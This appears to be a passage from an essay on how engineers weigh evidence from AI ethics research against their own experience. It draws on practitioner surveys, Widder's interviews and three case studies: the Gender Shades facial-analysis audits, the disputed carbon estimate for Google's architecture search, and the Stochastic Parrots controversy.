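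Practitioners and academics also widely believed in the "delayed issue effect", the idea that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the system. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) mentions a study of 171 industry projects that found no evidence for this effect.

One person's experience is a small sample, and memory biases it. Devanbu and colleagues point out that a developer who once had a terrible time repairing a colleague's bad fix may forget the many fixes that caused no trouble. They ask how we would feel about a doctor who relied far more on personal experience than on research.

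Experience is probably an even worse guide to whether a hiring model is unfair, because developers see the bugs in their own code but rarely meet the people their models reject.

### When a sceptic can ask for more

Engineers can have good reasons to doubt a published finding. Devanbu and colleagues explain that a surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one from an equally careful study.

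Suppose researchers test 400 claims, of which 100 are true. Their tests confirm every true claim but also 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 100 true claims and 15 false ones, so 13% of the claims they confirm will be false. If only 20 of the 400 claims were true, they would confirm those 20 and 19 false ones, so nearly half of the claims they confirmed would be false.

An engineer who thinks bias in a hiring model is unlikely can reasonably ask for stronger evidence of it than a colleague who expects it. But that depends on why the engineer thinks it unlikely. If the reason is that nobody on the team has ever noticed any bias, the engineer's judgment is only as reliable as the team's experience.

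The same paper describes a proposal from medicine, where Chaloner and colleagues argued that researchers should find out what doctors believe before designing a trial. If most doctors doubt that a treatment works, the trial has to be large enough to persuade them, because otherwise patients won't benefit even if the treatment is good. AI ethics researchers could do the same. A study large enough to satisfy academic reviewers may be too small to persuade the engineers who would have to act on it. (No study is large enough for someone who has decided in advance that the claim is impossible.)

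### Research in a few sentences

Engineers may rarely base their beliefs on papers but still think well of research. For *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015) summarized 571 papers in a few sentences each and asked Microsoft staff how important the research was. The 512 participants gave 17,913 ratings. Excluding the 15% of responses that were "I don't understand", 71% of the ratings were "essential" or "worthwhile".

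The most experienced quarter of respondents gave one of those two ratings 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the least experienced quarter. For the two conferences that Lo and colleagues checked, practitioners' ratings did not correlate with how often other academics had cited a paper. *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research* (Carver, Dieste and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with papers from another conference and also concluded that the work was generally relevant to practitioners.

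About 3% of the ratings in the Microsoft survey were "unwise", and AI ethics researchers would recognize many of the reasons. Respondents said that some studies would lead to nothing actionable or wouldn't apply to other systems. "Developers are not alike", one wrote. Another objected that a proposal relied on requirements and design documents that most projects no longer had. The research they criticized was on their own subject and often by computer scientists, so some of engineers' objections to AI ethics research may be ones they have to research in general.

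Respondents saw each idea without the evidence for it, so their favourable ratings don't show that they believed the findings. The ideas they liked best were mostly tools for finding bugs, memory leaks and slow code. They might be less welcoming to a summary of findings that their product was harming people. Still, the results suggest that a short summary can make academic work seem relevant to people who would never look up the paper.

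### The missing survey

No published survey seems to measure directly how much practitioners trust AI ethics research. The closest are surveys of AI researchers, many of whom work at universities and don't build products.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 524 machine-learning researchers which institutions they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. The survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents' trust in scientific organisations to serve the public also doesn't show that they would believe a particular paper about bias.

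Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked US-based scientists who had published on AI how often they had read about its ethics or effects on society in the past three years. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), they averaged 3.2. The average for citing such work was 2.5. About 12% of respondents were social scientists, who read and cited somewhat more of it than the others, so the averages for computer scientists may be a little lower.

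Bao also asked who should have a say in developing AI regulation. University scientists had the most support, at 91%, followed by regulatory agencies at 79% and citizens at 76%. Large technology companies had only 47%. But the respondents had all published academic articles, so their strong support for university scientists isn't surprising.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, covers the largest recent survey, which was run in summer 2024 and had 4,260 respondents. It reports that AI researchers want the technology to reflect human values but "do not pay attention to social science research". Bao's averages, by contrast, suggest that American researchers read at least some work on AI and society.

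O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyse the same survey. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Researchers in companies were about as likely as those in universities to think that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. Researchers who believe this have a reason to discount a sociologist's paper before reading it. But fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are a poor guide to opinion in product teams.

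There is also little survey data on specialists' opinions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* lists large surveys of AI ethics practitioners as future work. A good survey of engineers would ask about specific findings, because "AI ethics research" could mean anything from a fairness proof to an essay on human dignity. It would also ask how much they trust research on a technical subject such as software security. Without that comparison, we couldn't tell distrust of ethics research from a general preference for experience over papers.

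### Ethics as a chore

For now, interviews are more informative about what practitioners accept as evidence. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) examines what makes colleagues treat an ethical concern as legitimate. Widder interviewed 75 people between 2021 and 2023, mostly at companies in North America and Europe, along with open-source contributors, academics and activists. Of these, 57 were men, 13 were women and four were non-binary.

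Widder often asked people which parts of their work were exciting and which were a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a new system, including ethics questionnaires and often model cards. One person called it "light work". A machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the release steps for a product. Her colleagues then left her to do them for every later product because she knew how.

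Most engineers dislike all paperwork, so this doesn't show that they look down on ethics in particular. But if they mainly encounter ethics as a form to fill in before a launch, they are unlikely to see it as a source of knowledge about their product.

### Two people, two answers

Some practitioners tried to give ethics work more standing by making it resemble engineering. One AI engineer complained that much of a model card was "subjective", because a colleague with the same model and data might answer the questions differently. His team was building software to fill in the cards with figures computed from the model and data, and he hadn't decided whether the job needed a person.

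Widder thinks this engineer wanted model cards to settle ethical questions, when the cards should open those questions up for debate. But some questions on a card have a single correct answer. For example, the rejection rate for women should be the same whoever fills in the card, and software is less likely than a tired engineer to copy it incorrectly.

Other questions, such as what the hiring model is for, need a person to answer them. One engineer might write that it ranks applicants for a recruiter to read, while another writes that it rejects everyone below a certain score. Calculations on the training data would not settle which is right. The team needs to discover this disagreement before launch, and a program that gave only one answer would hide it.

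In a group discussion about AI ethics that Widder observed, participants repeatedly supported their points with outside sources, including *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, *Bowling Alone* and a study from "1998 or 96, something like that". One participant later recommended *The Checklist Manifesto*. None of these books is about AI. Citing them may show that an argument comes from a respectable source, but the books contain no evidence about the product under discussion.

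This seems to conflict with the Microsoft survey, in which developers said experience influenced them far more than anything they had read. Perhaps people consult books about ethics because they think their own experience doesn't count on ethical questions. They may also form their opinions in some other way and then cite books to win an argument.

### White hands in virtual reality

One of Widder's interviewees tried both kinds of evidence. She was the only woman of colour on her team, and worked on virtual reality software that showed users white hands in place of their own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the product with one hand, both of which a well-known competitor already offered.

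She first cited papers on how diversity helps a product and brings users back. When that failed, she told the team how it felt to see white hands in place of hers, and said that users might feel it more strongly than she did. She worried that colleagues would attribute her view to her being a woman of colour, and she didn't want to "rock the boat too much". The team added neither feature. Someone told her that nobody had asked for it. The hands became grey for everyone, which she disliked and called a "colorblind" solution.

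Widder concludes that ethics work based on numbers and outside authority has gained some legitimacy, while concerns based on personal experience often have not. Widder also argues that model cards and similar tools risk making AI ethics respectable to the same extent that they push lived experience out of it.

The virtual reality case only weakly supports that trade-off, because the papers also failed. "Nobody asked for it" is an objection about demand, and the company might have said the same to someone who presented a spreadsheet. The interviews also can't establish an exact trade-off between the two kinds of evidence. Some interviewees had come forward after employers ignored their concerns, so the study probably includes more failed complaints than a random sample would.

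Another of Widder's cases suggests that teams can take personal experience seriously when it helps the product. People at a company developing a body-scanning health app tried the scanner on themselves. The team recognised that a scan might motivate one user and make another feel worse about their body, so it added a tutorial to prepare people for the results. The interviewee attributed this partly to the team's "passion for the user, for the customer".

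### Humble technical practices

Widder accepts quantitative research but asks the people who do it to adopt "humble technical practices", which means making clear what their methods can't reveal and directing their audience to other sources of knowledge. This goes beyond a study's usual limitations section, which mostly covers technical flaws. Widder also wants people harmed by AI to have a platform, and notes that they often receive no pay for describing experiences that academics are paid to collect. The proposal also includes audits led by activists and affected communities.

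A humble practice might be a note beside the rejection rates on the hiring model's card. The note could explain that the figures cover only people who applied, so they can't show whether the company's reputation put women off applying, and name an applicants' group that has looked into this. It would take a few minutes to write, but it could become boilerplate that nobody reads, and Widder offers no test of whether it would change a decision.

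### Why engineers ask for numbers

Engineers have good reason to want measurements. If a junior employee reports a hiring model's rejection rates, anyone on the team can rerun the model to check them, so the employee doesn't need to be likeable or senior to be believed. A personal account is harder to check, so listeners have to judge the speaker, and their prejudices can influence that judgement.

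A single account may also be unrepresentative. The criticism that Devanbu and colleagues make of developers' experience applies to everyone else's. A woman the model rejected can't tell from that alone whether it treats women worse than men, because it also rejects many men. People in the same group can also disagree, as the body-scanning team expected its users to. Widder calls sharing lived experience "the preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics practice, but sharing experience offers no way to choose between two sincere people who want opposite things.

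But the number of accounts needed depends on the claim. The virtual reality developer would need a survey to show that most users dislike the white hands, but she needed only one headset to show that the software gives a dark-skinned user white hands, and any colleague could have put it on and looked. Engineers already reason this way about bugs. They accept that a program crashes without asking for a representative sample, although they may want to know how often it crashes before they postpone other work to fix it.

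It is also inconsistent for engineers to trust their own years of experience with software but dismiss a colleague's years of experience of having dark skin because it is personal.

### What measurements miss

The main reply to the engineers is that someone has to notice a harm before anyone can count it. A company won't compare rejection rates for women over fifty until someone thinks age and sex together might matter. The people affected are often the first to think of it. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women named bias as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 4% of men. Most women named something else. Women's experience of bias is one plausible explanation for the difference, though the survey can't confirm it.

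Some people affected by a product never appear in the company's data. One of Widder's interviewees described a street vendor who sold juice at a busy gathering place and lost his livelihood as people took to delivery apps. A delivery company could study every order on its app without finding him, because he was neither a customer nor a courier. A researcher can learn from his story to include street vendors when studying the apps' effects, but can't conclude from it that apps ruin vendors in general, since trade might have fallen for other reasons.

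Statistics are also least informative about small groups. Suppose the hiring model rejects half of all applicants but 60% of deaf applicants. If 2,000 deaf people apply, it rejects about 1,200 instead of the expected 1,000, and chance is not a believable explanation. If only 20 apply, it rejects about 12 instead of 10. A model that treated deaf applicants like everyone else would reject 12 or more of the 20 about a quarter of the time by chance, so an engineer who looked only at the figures would reasonably see nothing wrong. An engineer who talked to a few of the 12 might learn that the application included a video without captions, and could then confirm the fault by watching it.

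Engineers are therefore right to want numbers before they believe that a harm is common, but they should not need numbers to start looking for it.

### Which part of a claim numbers can settle

Different kinds of evidence support the three parts of an ethics claim. The virtual reality developer was saying that the white hands bothered some users, that this mattered, and that the company should offer a choice.

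| Part of the claim | What numbers can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The white hands bother some users | How many users see hands unlike their own, and how many say they mind | Problems nobody has thought to ask about, and effects on very small groups |
| This matters morally | How many people it affects, and how strongly they say they feel | Whether the company owes them anything |
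| The company should offer a choice of colours | The cost, and any effect on sales | Whether to do it if it loses money |

Numbers can affect moral judgments too, since a harm to a million people is usually worse than the same harm to ten. A maker of deepfakes told Widder that he wanted an "objective" conversation about their benefits and disadvantages. He accepted that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography, but said that nobody knew how many users were making it and that those fakes weren't up to professional standards. Better figures would help a government decide how urgently to act. They wouldn't change whether putting a woman's face into pornography without her consent wrongs her, and even a low-quality fake can humiliate her.

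It is easy to collect the wrong facts for the third part. "Nobody asked for it" is weak evidence about demand, because the developer had asked, and Widder points out that the company evidently counted only paying users. That count would have missed people who disliked the white hands enough to stay away.

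## Three published claims and how companies judged them

Companies have acted on some published ethics claims within months and resisted others for years. Three disputes are documented well enough to show why. All three became famous because people argued about them, so they are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary papers, which companies may never notice.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. They ran these through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but mislabelled between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

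An average would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's product was wrong about only 6.3% of the faces, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the sample, accounted for about 70% of its mistakes. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, also notes that the gaps grew when the auditors considered sex and skin type together.

Because the African photographs might have been worse than the others, Buolamwini and Gebru also compared South Africans with one another, and the gap remained.

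The companies received the results before publication. IBM repeated the test, acknowledged a problem and announced a new version, which it said mislabelled about 3.5% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve, and in June 2018 it announced that errors on darker-skinned people had fallen by a factor of up to 20, partly because it had collected more varied training photographs. Megvii did not reply publicly.

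Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the audit in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men mislabelled, first audit | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, first audit | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
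| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, their products should have been better than this by 2018. They may have improved from something even worse, since nobody had measured them earlier, but the simplest explanation is that public criticism pushed the other three companies to act. IBM's result was also far from the 3.5% the company had reported, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat a company's own test.

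### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result of "Actionable Auditing" in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, argued that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from matching it to a photograph of a suspect. He also complained that the auditors had tested an outdated version and ignored the confidence threshold that Amazon recommended. Amazon's own test of about 12,000 photographs had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

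The distinction between gender classification and face matching matters because software can mislabel a woman's sex and still match her photograph correctly. The 31% figure was therefore not the rate at which Amazon's product would send police to the wrong person. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and Raji and Buolamwini tested the version customers were using in August 2018. A stricter confidence threshold would have made the software leave some faces unlabeled instead of labeling them wrongly. Amazon didn't release its 12,000 photographs, so nobody else could repeat its test.

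Amazon may still have fixed the problem by then. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later audit of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai. No auditor had publicly tested Clarifai on gender classification before, and it had notably larger gaps on that task than the other two. This fits the idea that companies fix what auditors have measured, though the later audit used a different set of photographs.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that common training sets consist of celebrities and favour light-skinned people. But *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a study by Muthukumar which concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect on the software's decisions. Hair, make-up or something else that varies between groups might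 matter more. If so, engineers would need to fix the software differently, but the effect on a woman it labels as a man would be the same.

The recommendation probably mattered more to Amazon than the measurement. Civil rights groups were already campaigning against police use of its software, and in April 2019 dozens of AI researchers signed a letter that defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling the software to police. A company can improve its training photographs at little cost, but Amazon would have to give up a line of business to stop selling to police. It did not suspend police use until June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. IBM abandoned general-purpose facial recognition in the same week. The protests explain the timing better than the audit does, but protesters could cite the audit. Widder notes that *Gender Shades* had also been cited in testimony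 before the US Congress, a sign of how much authority numbers can give an ethics claim.

In 2019 IBM released nearly a million photographs from the website Flickr to help researchers make face analysis fairer. The release drew complaints because nobody had asked the people in the photographs for permission.

### The carbon footprint of a model search

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models. Most of the estimates were modest, such as 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that combines all greenhouse gases) for a large version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The largest was 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

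That figure was for a neural architecture search at Google, an automated test of about 15,000 variations on the Transformer to find a better one. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search.

Both sides multiplied the hours the chips ran by one chip's hourly emissions, so it is easy to see where they differ.

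| | Original estimate | Same chips, correct task | Google's actual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,192,960 | 117,480 | 32,633 |
| Emissions per chip-hour | 0.130 kg | 0.130 kg | 0.099 kg |
| Total emissions | 284 tonnes | 15.2 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Strubell and colleagues knew that the search had taken 979 million training steps, but they assumed that each step trained a full-size model on eight graphics chips. Google had compared the designs using a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of data, which needed one chip instead of eight. Together, these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high.

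The remaining factor of nearly five came from the hardware and the data centre. Google's own chips did this work 3.6 times as fast as the graphics chips assumed in the estimate, and its data centre used less electricity for cooling and other overheads. The electricity in Georgia, where the search ran, was slightly dirtier than the American average, so clean power did not contribute to the difference.

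### What outsiders could have known

Patterson and colleagues admitted that the details needed for an accurate estimate were "scattered in several subsections" of Google's original paper. Outsiders also had no public figure for how much power Google's chips used, and they didn't know which data centre had run the search. Strubell and colleagues therefore calculated the emissions from running the search on ordinary chips in an average data centre.

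But "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" already included the most important number. The table containing the 284-tonne estimate has another row for the same search, which lists 32,623 hours on a single Google chip, almost exactly the figure Google later confirmed. The researchers left the emissions in that row blank because they didn't know the chip's power consumption. If they had guessed 200 watts, their formula would have given about 4.5 tonnes.

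The two rows also imply that one Google chip did the work of 67 graphics chips. An author, a reviewer or one of the many people who cited the paper should have found that suspicious, though it is much easier to spot in hindsight. Company secrecy therefore explains only part of the error, most of which came from misreading a badly organised paper.

Other people then made a bigger mistake by treating the one-off search as the cost of training any model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces this to a widely shared tweet by one of the estimate's authors, which showed the "five cars" figure in a table. The table listed the search under the heading "Training one model", which probably added to the confusion. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in 2025, and nine still repeated the claim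 about cars.

Google's researchers were right about this confusion, but they chose a flattering comparison. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote that training the model found by the search emits only 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes some writers had attributed to it. They got 2.4 kg by subtracting Google's purchases of clean energy. Their own 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg before the subtraction, so by that measure the popular figure was about 20,000 times too high.

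This dispute came closest of the three to how scientific disagreement is supposed to work. Google had an interest in a lower figure, but it published the calculation, so anyone can check the factor of 18.7 against the original papers without trusting Google. Patterson and colleagues thanked Strubell for suggestions and endorsed the recommendation that researchers report how long their models take to train. The research also changed an engineering decision before publication, when some Google employees who had read early drafts moved the training of a large model to a data centre with lower emissions.

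### Emissions and disclosure since the correction

Training some later models emitted more than the "five cars" estimate, even though that estimate was 88 times too high for the 2018 search it described. Patterson and colleagues, who corrected the estimate, calculated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure. Luccioni and colleagues cite later developer reports of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family, the latter 40 times the disputed figure.

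The Google team's 2022 paper predicted that if everyone adopted efficient methods, the total footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade. But Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, to roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, and its total emissions rose 18%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, so they don't directly test a prediction about training. The sources of Google's emissions do support another point in the 2022 paper, that manufacturing the hardware was probably a bigger climate problem than running it. Google's operational emissions fell 2% while those of its supply chain rose 25%, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026).

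Several companies have also published figures for individual prompts. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Counting only the active AI chips, as many outside researchers do, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The paper leaves out training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt without saying what that covered. These figures can't be used to judge which assistant is more efficient, because one is a median and the other an average.

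Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) also counts the manufacture of servers. It estimates emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for training the Large 2 model and 18 months of use, and 1.14 grams for a typical reply. Mistral suggests making it mandatory to report both kinds of figure.

Most developers publish nothing comparable. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when 10% of notable new models came with some figure for energy or emissions, according to Luccioni and colleagues. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found such information for fewer than 0.2% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. OpenAI and Anthropic still had not disclosed their emissions in August 2026, according to Raimonde and Maxwell's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). A California law was due to require large companies to report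 emissions starting in November. But both firms rent much of their computing, so they might be able to classify the resulting emissions as supply-chain emissions and report them a year later. A recent court ruling could make it harder still to track AI's full footprint, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

Seven years after the original estimate, companies and academics agree that developers should publish these numbers, but most developers don't. An outsider who wants to know how much energy it took to train a leading model would have to estimate it, much as Strubell and colleagues did.

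### Stochastic Parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains no new experiment. It is a review and an argument about language models, whose size was then growing quickly. Its main claims were:

- Training ever larger models has environmental and financial costs, which fall partly on people who get little benefit from them.
- Text collected from the internet over-represents some people and views, and a model trained on it will reproduce their prejudices.
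- Developers collect more text than they can document, so nobody knows what is in it.
- A language model combines words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning", but readers will take its fluent text for the work of someone who understands it.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers weigh these risks before building a model, spend more on choosing and documenting data, and pursue research that doesn't depend on model size.

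Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team, and several of her co-authors also worked at Google. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email to staff in December. He wrote that the draft was submitted for internal review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it.

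Gebru asked for several things, including the names of the people who had criticised the draft, and wrote that if Google refused she would arrange a date to leave. Google refused and ended her employment immediately. Dean described this as accepting her resignation, but Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her. In the message ending her employment, Google also said that an email she had sent to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expects of a manager.

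"Fired" seems the more natural word when someone offers to negotiate a leaving date and the employer makes it effective immediately, though Gebru did raise the possibility of leaving. Calling it a firing or a resignation doesn't settle whether the objections to the paper were sound.

### Were Google's objections fair?

Dean had a point about the environmental section. It repeated the 284-tonne estimate, which was 88 times too high. But Google published the correction only in April 2021, a month after the paper appeared at FAccT, so the paper couldn't have cited it. The tone had also changed in the correction, where Dean and his co-authors wrote that Bender and Gebru had raised "several legitimate issues". In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues listed *Stochastic Parrots* among the papers that had repeated the estimate and called this "understandable".

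The objection about bias was partly fair too. Developers have since become much better at stopping models from producing openly offensive text, which a reader of the paper might not have expected. But missing references are usually a reason to ask for a revision, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Adding a paragraph on efficiency and another on reducing bias would have taken a few days, and the authors had months before the final version was due.

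The complaint about the deadline is hard to judge from outside. Nicolas Le Roux, then a researcher at Google, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that questioned a technology it was investing in heavily, and the official explanation is incomplete. The managers may still have acted in good faith, since they might have thought the paper one-sided.

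### How the predictions have held up

The warning about fluent text has held up best. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and lawyers elsewhere have since made the same mistake.

The prediction about prejudice was right, although the effects of that prejudice have become harder to see. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when nobody mentioned race. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive without removing this bias. The finding may not apply to the latest models.

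The paper relied on a bad number for energy use but was right about the direction. Its focus on training is now dated, however. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) describes the final training run as a shrinking part of an AI company's total impact, as more of the energy goes to other work.

The parrot comparison has held up least well. Today's leading models write complex, working software and produce new mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Anyone who took the title to mean that language models could only rearrange familiar phrases was wrong. The paper's stricter claim, that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning, is partly philosophical, so no list of achievements can refute it. But it describes current models less well, because companies also train them on images and reward them for correct answers.

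Companies mostly ignored the recommendation to think harder before building larger models. People who value what those models can now do may be glad of this, even if they accept every warning about bias and energy use.

### Repeatable measurements and expensive remedies

| | Gender Shades | Carbon estimate | Stochastic Parrots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company repeat the measurement? | Yes, easily | Yes, and only Google could do so fully | Only for some claims, since it was a review |
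| Was the remedy cheap? | Yes for better accuracy, no for ending police sales | Yes for reporting emissions, no for training less | No: it meant slower growth and costly work on data |
| Where was the critic? | Outside, though Gebru then worked at Microsoft | Outside, at a university | Both inside and outside Google |
| What did the company object to? | Amazon: the fact, and its relevance to policing | The fact | Officially, the missing research |
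| Was the objection justified? | Partly | Yes | Partly, but not as a reason to withdraw the paper |

Lange and colleagues' account of trust, based on Google's ethics workshops, explains some of this. They found that engineers listen to people who know the technology and whose advice is relevant to their work. *Gender Shades* did well on both counts because it tested the companies' own products and reported the results in a form their engineers already used. It also gave the engineers a way to improve those products.

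Gebru's later experience is harder to explain by distance from engineering. By 2020 she worked at Google and had helped write both *Gender Shades* and the paper that introduced model cards. If distance were the main reason that companies dismiss ethics research, her criticism in *Stochastic Parrots* should have been received unusually well. But the paper lacked "alignment", the sense that ethics supports what the organisation is trying to do. It questioned whether Google should keep building larger models, and more technical knowledge would not have made that question welcome.

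The cost of the remedy seems to explain the companies' responses better than whether the critic was an insider. IBM and Microsoft accepted a finding from outsiders that they could address by retraining a model. Amazon disputed the same kind of finding when campaigners were asking it to give up customers. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from the other differences. *Gender Shades* was also easier to verify than *Stochastic Parrots*, and the dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* was mixed up with a quarrel between Gebru and her managers.

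Self-interest is a poor way to tell a justified correction from a dismissal, because every company here stood to gain from its objection, and Google was still right about the carbon estimate. A better test is what the company offered in place of the claim it rejected. Patterson and colleagues gave a new number and showed how they calculated it. Amazon gave a new result but didn't release the photographs. In December 2020 Google told its staff that research on efficiency existed but didn't give them the 3.2-tonne figure, which would have been its best argument.
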